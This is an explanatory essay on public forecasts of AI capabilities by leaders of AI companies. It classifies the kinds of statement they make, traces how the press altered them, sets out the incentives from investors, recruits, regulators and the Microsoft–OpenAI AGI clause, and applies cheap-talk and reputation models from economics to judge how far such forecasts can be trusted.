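# Public Capability Forecasts by AI Companies: Incentives, Track Record and How to Use Them

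## What AI companies predict, and what kind of statement each prediction is

The leaders of the top AI companies often predict in interviews, essays, livestreams and letters to governments what their systems will be able to do, and by when. The main companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia also make predictions. A company forecast is any such public statement about what AI will be able to do, or will cause, by some future time. Officials and investors plan around these forecasts, and newspapers repeat them, often in altered form. Readers have to work out what a forecast actually claimed before they can judge whether it is honest or accurate.

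### One sentence about code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Asked about jobs, he said AI was moving fastest in programming. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said, meaning a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

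The date is the clearest part. Three to six months from that evening runs from 10 June to 10 September 2025.

The event and its scope are much harder to determine. Amodei did not say whether he meant all the world's code, that of large software firms, or Anthropic's own, and he did not say how to measure it. Commenters disagreed about this under a yearly list of AI predictions that jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compiles and grades. One objected that a global count of lines is uninteresting because a trivial script can generate any number of them. Another guessed that Amodei meant economically useful code, since the question had been about jobs. Even an exact count would not show the practical effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted in late 2025 that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20 to 40 percent, at a time when AI probably wrote most of the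 code they committed.

Amodei's only indication of how likely he considers the prediction about code is "I think". Earlier in the talk he gave "70 or 80 percent confidence", but for a different claim, that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. There is no basis for applying that number to the prediction about code.

The forecast lacks resolution criteria, meaning a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. A usable rule might be that the forecast is correct if an AI model produced at least 90 percent of all lines in the changes that five named companies merged in the first week of September 2025. Nobody agreed on such a rule beforehand, which is a large part of why people still dispute whether the forecast was correct.

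Without stated probabilities, forecasts also can't be checked for calibration, which is the match between those probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "70 percent" on ten occasions is right on about seven of them, so one miss proves little. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with numbers attached, which company leaders seldom supply. They grade their own forecasts loosely. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times the length of a three-to-six-month one.

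Amodei then made a weaker claim, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure. That week, Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in its article but omitted it from the photo caption. Entrepreneur also dropped it, telling readers he had said AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year". By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting the original forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which weakens the claim and moves the deadline to December 2025.

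### Five kinds of statement

Statements called predictions include at least five kinds of claim, which differ in what would prove the speaker wrong. Changing "may" to "will" turns one kind into another.

A forecast asserts that something will probably happen. In March 2025, on a web page summarising its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" between late 2026 and early 2027. The term "powerful AI" is Anthropic's own, and Amodei had defined it in an essay of October 2024. Such a system

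- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
- has every interface open to a person working at a computer;
- completes by itself tasks that take hours, days or weeks;
- can operate existing laboratory equipment and robots through a computer;
- runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
- and can set those copies to work separately or together.

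The list that Anthropic gave the White House omits the last two conditions and requires only that the system match or exceed Nobel laureates, so its standard is somewhat easier to meet. Redwood Research proposed resolution criteria for the forecast, based on the inference that powerful AI could almost fully automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems are plainly incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

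A statement of possibility claims far less. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay with the definition, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer, so his statement will not be false if 2026 ends without it. Yet Anthropic's web page cites this essay as the source of its "we expect". The formal submission behind the page, which Anthropic (2025) sent on 6 March, says that powerful AI may arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its first page also states, without a hedge, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. A single government office could therefore have found three different levels of commitment from one company. Redwood Research read "we expect" as a probability above 50 percent and "could" as perhaps above 25 percent, and settled on about 50 percent for scoring. That seems fair, but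 it is Redwood's interpretation, since the literal meaning of "could" is compatible with a probability of 5 percent.

A target is a date a company is working towards, which need not be the date it expects. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced targets for two systems: an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added in a post that the company might totally fail. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described these as goals. But TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* said OpenAI expected its models to work like interns within the year, and a columnist at The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". The distinction matters because managers sometimes set a date they have a one-in-three chance of meeting to make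 people hurry, and missing such a date doesn't mean they misjudged. A target still carries some information, since a company would look foolish announcing one that its own engineers thought absurd.

Then there are conditional warnings, which say what follows if something else holds. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026 on the dangers of powerful AI, wrote that if the exponential growth in AI's abilities continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He said in the same sentence that the continuation "is not certain". To get a forecast out of this, a reader has to supply the probability of the condition:

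P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome if the condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(outcome without it)

Someone who gives continued growth a 60 percent chance, and the outcome a 90 percent chance if growth continues, puts the chance of both at 54 percent, which is far from the certainty of "cannot possibly". Amodei's unconditional view, given a few paragraphs later, is that powerful AI has a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a very strong chance of arriving in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a "strong belief" that the world will face it within a year or two.

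A claim about present ability often settles a prediction but is not one itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that "according to our measurements" the company had reached its research-intern goal. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders can in principle check such a claim immediately, but OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. To its credit, it also reported a complication, which is that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. Similarly, Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. This is a present-tense version of Amodei's 90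 percent prediction, and it specifies the scope that he had left open ten months earlier.

### AGI and timelines

Much of the public argument is about timelines, which are people's estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. More precise definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023 instead of a single threshold, according to a comparison of definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Amodei, one of the most frequent forecasters, dislikes the term and wrote his definition of powerful AI to replace it. Altman, another frequent forecaster, called it "hugely overloaded" in remarks that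 TechRadar and others reported along with his targets.

The choice of definition can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, though the two descriptions sound nearly alike. The report also separates three dates that people tend to treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely used in products; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

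### What the leaders have said

The table lists statements from seven companies. The wording for Altman's first entry and for Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Suleyman and Zuckerberg comes from jessicata's list, which gives the year but no exact day. Altman's remark about 2030, made to the German newspaper *Die Welt*, comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's article *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, whose headline is much more definite than the quotation.

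| Speaker | Said | Wording | Deadline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Possibility |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Forecast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Forecast |
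| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | "I'd be very surprised" if no model does things people cannot | 2030 | Forecast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | "Our goal is" a true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI that invents theories as Einstein did: "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Forecast |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Forecast |
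| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Forecast |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | AI that acts over unlimited time spans: "by the end of next year" | End of 2026 | Forecast |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for Meta's coding-agent projects | 12 to 18 months on | Forecast ("I would guess") |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June 2025 | Disagrees with almost everything Amodei says about AI | None | Dismissal |

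The predicted dates mostly fall between 2026 and 2030, but the predicted events differ widely. Musk meant AI "smarter than any human at anything". Hassabis asked whether AI could invent relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, a test few living scientists would pass, so his later date does not show that he expects slower progress. Only Legg gave a probability. Zuckerberg's prediction is the easiest to score because he specified whose code he meant and excluded autocomplete.

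Huang's remark was part of a quarrel with Dario Amodei that had grown by August, as Lichtenberg (2025) described in the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. The remark names no event or date, so it can never be marked wrong, a risk that bold forecasters at least take. The sample also leans towards bold forecasts. jessicata acknowledges that, across the whole list, people who make notable predictions about the near term tend to expect a lot from it.

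### Why anyone listens

Governments ask for these views. Anthropic's March 2025 submission, for example, answered a formal White House request for information. One reason to ask is that the companies see models before anyone else does. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he could feel the pace of progress partly from how "the next few months of models are shaping up" inside Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman said OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them.

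Companies also know their own spending plans. Anthropic told the White House that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of electric power by 2027, an estimate based on what it and its rivals intended to build. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because investors lose money when they are wrong. They add that governments would have to prepare much faster if the laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right. That is a good reason to consider the forecasts. But in the document where it predicted powerful AI, Anthropic also asked the White House for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry.

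## How one forecast can serve investors, recruits, regulators and safety advocacy

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast gave several audiences reasons to act, without a separate message for each. It gave an official who took it seriously a reason to act on chips and power immediately, an investor a reason to buy in before the price rose, a young researcher a reason to apply for a job that year, and a legislator who feared a catastrophe a reason to start preparing. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that broad promises attract researchers, investors and citizens together, and outlast disappointment better than narrow ones because their makers can reinterpret them. The paper is theoretical and assumes that the promises are inflated. It also defines "deep hype" as promises set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them, which fits talk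 of a transformed civilisation much better than it fits a claim about late 2026.

Shading a date means stating it earlier, later or more firmly than one believes it. A forecaster's motive for shading indicates which way an error would probably lean, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster shaded the date. Listeners can still learn something from a forecaster who has a motive.

### Investors

Investors decide whether to buy into a company, at what price and how soon, and an early date helps the seller on all three. Suppose a fund expects a stake to be worth $1 billion once AI can do most office work, and wants a return of 30 percent a year on risky investments. The most it should pay today is

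price today = $1 billion ÷ 1.3^(years until then)

That comes to about $73 million if the day is ten years away and $455 million if it is three. The calculation is crude, since a real fund would also consider the chance of getting nothing, but it shows that changing the date alone can multiply a price by about six.

A forecast with a date can also press investors to act soon. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's investor slides. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which relayed the story, reports that the company wanted as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would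 be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this could not sensibly wait until 2027 to see who was winning. It is unclear whether "anyone" included OpenAI or meant only newcomers, and the claim is much bolder if it included OpenAI. The words about automating the economy would have been a warning about jobs in a newspaper, but here they described the size of the market.

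Investors also like prudence, so some of what they hear is cautious. When Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked Amodei in 2024 about the timelines of scaling, Amodei replied, "I can't predict it" (quoted in Dubach's *Two Anthropics*). In an interview with Fortune, Amodei also mocked rivals' data-centre announcements as "kind of frothy". Fortune noted that projections given to investors had Anthropic breaking even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. A company that presents itself as a careful spender benefits when its rivals' plans look inflated.

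### Recruits

AI researchers can choose among several companies, and they often take part of their pay in shares. A forecast with an early date makes those shares look more valuable to them, as it does to an investment fund. Someone who expects machines to take over AI research in 2028 may also decide that a five-year doctorate is a poor use of time, and that the only way to influence the outcome is to join a leading company before then.

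OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company's October 2025 recapitalisation lets it "raise capital and attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission", and that all stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in its value. So OpenAI needs recruits and can reward them if the company grows. The page doesn't say that forecasting dates for new capabilities helps OpenAI hire; that link is an inference.

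Recruits are hard to mislead because they can ask a company's employees what they expect. Redwood Research knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder, who expected powerful AI as early as the company officially forecast, though it thought many employees expected it only somewhat later. A very early date can even put recruits off, since a newcomer can contribute little to a project that will be finished in six months.

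Some people are also attracted to companies that take the dangers of AI seriously. Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much weight on commercial products, and Dubach counts roughly fourteen OpenAI researchers who followed Amodei out. An essay on the risks of AI may attract people like these more than a large valuation would.

### Officials, and one forecast in three strengths

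Officials write rules, grant permits and buy software. Because they hold office for only a few years, they tend to leave anything that falls after their term to their successors. A forecast that falls within their term makes the problem theirs to deal with. Anthropic's submission to the White House science office said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", then asked the government to act in several areas.

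Some of Anthropic's requests depend heavily on when powerful AI arrives. It wanted the government to put export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, and to reconsider a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. A two-year lead in chips matters far more if powerful AI arrives within those two years than if it arrives in 2045. The request for 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 depends more on how many data centres the industry builds than on whether the AI running in them matches Nobel laureates. Anthropic also proposed that the government find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. Anthropic sells AI for that purpose, and a customer who expects rapid progress has more reason to start buying.

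Set side by side, the three versions of the forecast behind these requests differ in who speaks and in what they leave out.

| Text | Speaker | Wording | Chance of a much later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Amodei: "I think" | "could come as early as 2026" | Stated: it could take "much longer" |
| Submission to the White House, 6 March 2025 | Anthropic: "we anticipate" | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Left out, though "could" allows for it |
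| Web page about the submission, March 2025 | Anthropic: "we expect" | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Left out |

The phrases "as early as" and "as soon as" give the earliest date in a range. The web page presents that date as the whole range. In the essay that the page cites, Amodei set timing aside and assumed powerful AI would come "reasonably soon" so that he could discuss the five to ten years after it arrives. A colleague summarising in a hurry could have mistaken this assumption for a prediction.

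The mismatch may have been a slip made in haste, or the company's view may have become firmer in the five months after the essay. Redwood Research, which spotted the mismatch and called it strange, reports that Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the stronger version, which is evidence against a mere slip. The stronger wording may also have been chosen because a web page has to hold the attention of journalists and the public, and "we expect" does that better than "could".

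Anthropic hedged the date of late 2026 or 2027 when writing to officials but stated it firmly to the public, so it did not simply toughen the forecast for the officials it wanted to persuade. But the document for officials also included the sentence about "this Administration", from which Redwood Research inferred a probability of perhaps 80 percent by January 2029. Redwood added that this could be consistent with a chance of only about 25 percent by early 2027. The document may therefore have been coherent, but a reader had to combine two sentences from different pages to see how.

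Other writers then changed the forecast further. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year", although Anthropic had not mentioned consumers and a company might keep such a system to itself for months. In a collection of dated forecasts, Lockwood cites the 2024 essay for the claim that Amodei "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* did keep the hedge "could take much longer" in its headline, but replaced "powerful AI" with "AGI", a term Amodei dislikes.

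Four months after the submission, the White House published its plan for AI. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own, including faster permits for data centres and power, and that it still wanted strict export controls. That isn't much evidence that the forecast persuaded anyone. Anthropic's submission had already praised the administration for making energy a priority from its first day, and the chip controls it was still asking for were the request that relied most on the forecast's early date.

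### Safety advocacy

People who warn about AI try to reach legislators, other companies and the public, who decide whether to prepare and how much to spend. A danger thirty years away gets little attention, so forecasting an early date also helps these warnings get heard.

The clearest case is Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, materialise somewhere in the world in about 2027. Fortune (2026) presented the essay as urging policymakers and industry to recognise what may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Amodei is more cautious about timing than the image of 50 million people suggests. He writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". He attributes this estimate to his October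 2024 essay, which gave 2026 as the earliest date, then a little over a year away. In January 2026, "1–2 years" meant 2027 or 2028, so the earliest date was still about as far away as before.

Someone who wants society to prepare has a reason to emphasize early dates without believing they are likely. Suppose that writing and enforcing good safety rules takes three years, and that the chance of powerful AI within three years is 20 percent. There is probably enough time, but delay would do harm if AI came early, so it is reasonable to discuss that possibility more than its probability alone would suggest. A listener who mistakes this emphasis for a best guess will expect powerful AI too soon. It is possible to argue for preparation without claiming that an early date is likely. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, called even that "very concerning",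 and argued that society was preparing far too little.

When an AI company warns that its technology is dangerous, it also describes a valuable product. Anthropic showed the January essay to Axios before publication, and the resulting article followed the grave warning with the success of Anthropic's new coding tools, which it called "the talk of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's Mythos model can find weaknesses in software and chain them together into an attack. According to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026), fears for power grids and banks had led the company to limit Mythos to selected users, who were to find and patch flaws in their own software. The same article reported that Anthropic expected to offer models of that class to all customers "in the coming weeks". Those customers would be paying partly for the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict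 Mythos.

### Reasons to say less

A bold forecast can also harm a company's standing with these same audiences. Predicting that dangerous AI will arrive soon invites rules that bind the company itself. Anthropic accepted this in its White House submission, writing that if evidence of critical national security risks appears, the government should require developers like itself to test for them. A company that wants to avoid such a requirement has an incentive to describe the danger as remote.

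A chief executive who announces that AI will replace office workers gives voters a reason to oppose the next data centre and customers' employees a reason to resist the software. Microsoft has more at stake than most companies because it sells much of its office software by the user. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive said that many agents may come to do the work but that "you still have a knowledge worker" directing them, and that changing how companies work would take time. Nadella has watched large organisations adopt software for decades and may well be right, but the future he describes is also one in which Microsoft keeps its customers.

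Nvidia sells more chips when people expect fast AI progress, so it gains from large claims about how much computing the world will need. But claims that AI will soon be dangerous strengthen the case for export controls, which cost it sales in China. These interests are the background to Jensen Huang's attacks on Amodei's warnings.

Claims about benefits have a different problem, which is that people distrust them when they come from a company with something to sell. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had said little about AI's possible benefits. He wrote that companies that list the benefits can sound like propagandists, and that "sci-fi" talk makes people take the claims less seriously. He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. This is Amodei's own account of his motives,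 but the concern about credibility applies to any company, because past some point a bigger claim persuades fewer people. A company that sells shares to the public also has a legal reason for caution. Anthropic's S-1, the document it must file with the US securities regulator before selling them, carries liability for false statements.

### A contract that turned on the word AGI

For several years, a contract gave Microsoft and OpenAI opposite interests in when AGI would arrive. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. By 2023, OpenAI's website said that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system (CryptoSlate, *AGI is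 excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). Declaring AGI early would therefore have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest backer.

It was hard to decide what counted as AGI. OpenAI had a public definition and a five-level scale of progress that ended with AI doing the work of an organisation, but Fortune (2024) noted that it was unclear which level was AGI. The private contract was reportedly stricter. In December 2024 The Information described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If that is accurate, the contract used a different meaning of AGI from the one Altman used in interviews, and OpenAI could say publicly that AGI was close without triggering the contract's definition.

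Microsoft had a strong incentive to want a high threshold for AGI. In February 2025 Nadella told Patel that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 percent a year. Such growth would come years after the technology, if it came at all, because companies would first have to reorganise around it. Nadella's argument that spending on data centres must eventually meet real demand didn't depend on the contract, but his test would also have kept Microsoft's licence in force for a long time. According to Futurism, The Wall Street Journal reported that the remark stunned some OpenAI officials and that Microsoft was refusing to agree to a new contract unless it kept access after AGI.

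Some also claimed that OpenAI considered declaring AGI early, on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI* repeats the claim without a named source, and OpenAI made no such declaration. Fortune (2025) says more cautiously that people saw the clause as possible leverage and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement. The clause could give OpenAI leverage without a declaration if Microsoft thought one might come, and each public statement that AGI was near made that easier to believe.

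The companies changed the terms on 28 October 2025. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) published,

- an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI;
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI;
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first;
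- and OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI still stood to gain from an early date for AGI, since verification would end the revenue share and let it sell access to its models through other cloud companies. But it had less to gain than before, and it could no longer decide alone that AGI had arrived. Microsoft now had conflicting incentives. As a licensee it still preferred a late date, but it also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth some $135 billion that would gain value if the market believed AGI was close.

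The conflict ended six months later, on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and last until 2032. Willison interpreted this as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gave the same interpretation and added that Microsoft would now profit mainly as a shareholder. What either company said about AGI between 2019 and April 2026 should be weighed with the knowledge that money depended on how the term was applied. Since then, the two companies' interests in when AGI arrives have been much more alike.

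### The pushes side by side

Executives whose companies depend less on outside investors have sometimes given later dates. Lockwood records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose parent company has large advertising profits, expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, and that the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu put it more than ten years away. This pattern fits the incentives, but two cases are few, and honest disagreement or different definitions of AGI would produce the same pattern.

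| Company | Aim | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raise money | Earlier dates and larger claims; smaller claims about rivals' spending |
| Anthropic | Win export controls, power supply and federal customers | Earlier dates |
| Anthropic | Get governments to prepare for danger | Earlier dates |
| Anthropic | Avoid sounding like a propagandist | Smaller claims about benefits |
| OpenAI | Raise money and recruit | Earlier dates |
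| OpenAI | Escape obligations to Microsoft (until April 2026) | Earlier declaration of AGI |
| Microsoft | Keep its rights to OpenAI's technology (until April 2026) | Later declaration of AGI |
| Microsoft | Profit from its stake in OpenAI | Earlier dates |
| Microsoft | Sell software to offices | Smaller claims about replacing workers |
| Nvidia | Sell more chips | Larger claims about demand for computing |
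| Nvidia | Avoid export controls | Smaller claims about danger |
| Google DeepMind | Recruit | Earlier dates, with less pressure from fundraising |

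## When a forecast from an interested party still carries information

A listener who knows that a company gains from predicting early dates can learn something from its forecast without taking it at face value. Economists have studied this situation since the late 1970s, mostly with small mathematical models in which a "sender" knows something and a "receiver" has to act on what the sender says. The models leave out much of what makes AI hard to forecast, but they show how much information a biased sender can convey and what would help it convey more.

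### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that a biased sender in this position cannot credibly report the exact truth, and can at most convey which of several ranges it lies in.

The standard example uses a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender learns the number and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action, which is also a number. Each side loses the square of the distance between that action and the one it wanted:

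receiver's loss = (truth − action)²

sender's loss = (truth + b − action)²

The bias, b, is how much higher than the truth the sender wants the receiver to go.

Suppose everyone agrees that some AI capability will arrive within 20 years, with every date equally likely. On a scale from 0 (20 years away) to 1 (tomorrow), 0.1 equals two years. A government must choose a date to prepare for and wants to choose the true one. A company knows the true date but wants the government to prepare for a date two years too early, so b = 0.1.

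If the government believed exact dates, the company would name one that was two years early. The government would learn to add two years, the company would then name a date four years early, and the exaggeration would never settle. A vaguer message can hold, because the smallest possible exaggeration is then a big jump. Suppose the company says only "soon" or "not soon", and switches between them at some cutoff x. The government responds to each word with the average of the range it covers, which is x/2 for "not soon" and (1 + x)/2 for "soon". The arrangement is stable only if a company exactly at the cutoff doesn't care which word it uses, so the action it wants must lie halfway between those two averages:

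x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.5 − 2b

At b = 0.1 the split falls at 0.3, and the government infers 0.15 from "not soon" and 0.65 from "soon". In years, "soon" means 0 to 14 years away, or seven on average, and "not soon" means 14 to 20 years away, or 17 on average. A third message wouldn't fit. In *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives a rule for the cutoffs that makes each range 4b wider than the one below it, here 0.4. Three ranges would therefore take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 wide.

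| Bias b | How much too early the company wants the government to prepare | Messages the government can believe | What the "soonest" message covers | Fall in the government's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 year | 3 | The next 11 years | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 years | 2 | The next 14 years | 63% |
| 0.2 | 4 years | 2 | The next 18 years | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 5 years or more | 1 | All 20 years | 0% |

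At b = 0.25 the cutoff reaches zero. The company would say "soon" whatever the truth, so the word conveys nothing.

"Not soon" is more informative than "soon." With b = 0.1, hearing "soon" moves the government's best estimate from ten years to seven, while "not soon" moves it to 17. This is the basic reason to give extra weight to a statement against interest. On average, the company doesn't mislead the government, which knows the bias and allows for it. The bias only makes the company's words vaguer, and Wolitzky shows that this hurts both sides, so the company would be better off if it could make itself believable.

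AI forecasts fit several of the model's assumptions badly. The government in the example knows b, but outsiders can only guess how far a given company would like to move them, and sometimes in which direction. The model also assumes that the company knows the true date. Real leaders have only an estimate, so even an honest forecast passes on their uncertainty. Both sides must also share an understanding of what "soon" covers, which the model doesn't guarantee. There is always another stable outcome, in which listeners ignore everything and the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful.

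Probably the most important assumption is that the company wants listeners to believe a date only somewhat earlier than the true one. If it wants them to believe the earliest possible date regardless of the truth, its forecast can't convey anything about timing. Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts is over which of these describes the companies. A company that has to buy chips and hire staff for the real date, and would like officials to be ready when it comes, has much more in common with its listeners than one that only needs to close a funding round.

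Even a seller who only wants to make a sale can sometimes make a believable comparison. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a shop has two goods and the customer will buy at most one. If the shopkeeper says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the customer can believe it because the shopkeeper earns the same from either. Similarly, an AI company may be more believable about which abilities will come first than about when. But the shopkeeper has to be indifferent between the goods, and Wolitzky doubts that the result holds if the shopkeeper even slightly prefers to sell one of them. Anthropic sells coding tools, so its chief executive's remark that AI was moving fastest in programming doesn't meet that condition.

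### Several audiences for one message

A public forecast reaches investors, recruits, regulators and rivals at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. In its model, the speaker knows which of two possibilities is true and addresses two listeners. Suppose an AI company knows whether a capability is coming soon. Investors who expect it soon will put in more money, which is worth most to the company if it is about to need it. Regulators who expect it soon will impose rules, which cost the company most if they arrive years before the product.

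| The truth | Gain if investors believe "soon" | Cost if regulators believe "soon" | Net effect of saying "soon" in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | $3 billion | $1 billion | +$2 billion |
| Not soon | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$2 billion |

In private, the company would always tell investors that a capability was coming soon and regulators that it was not, so neither audience should believe what it says privately. When it has to tell both the same thing in public, it does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and one of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

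The result depends on the amounts. If early rules cost only half a billion dollars, the company would say "soon" in both cases and the public forecast would carry no information. A second audience can also make people less honest than they would be in private. For example, someone may write a less candid letter of recommendation if they know its subject will read it.

The audiences for an AI company's forecast often don't have opposed interests. An early date gives investors, recruits and the officials Anthropic wanted to act on chips more reason to act, so addressing one more of these groups does little to restrain the speaker. Nvidia's audiences are closer to being opposed, because the same talk of fast progress that sells its chips can bring export controls. Companies can also speak to audiences separately. Anthropic's leaked 2023 slides were for investors, and such leaks are useful because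 they let outsiders compare a company's private and public statements.

### Reputation

Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which gives a speaker who will need people's trust again next year a reason to be careful now. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002), a study of companies' forecasts of their own profits, describes an earlier model of Stocken's in which a manager who forecasts repeatedly almost always tells the truth. This result requires that the manager is patient, that investors judge the record over a long period, and that the later accounts are a good enough check on the forecast.

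A forecast of AGI meets these conditions poorly. It can be checked only once, after several years, and the speaker can then dispute the definition of AGI. A company that must raise billions this year may also care less about its reputation several years from now. Reputation should be a better check on short-term predictions with clear outcomes, such as the share of a company's own code that AI will write in 12 months.

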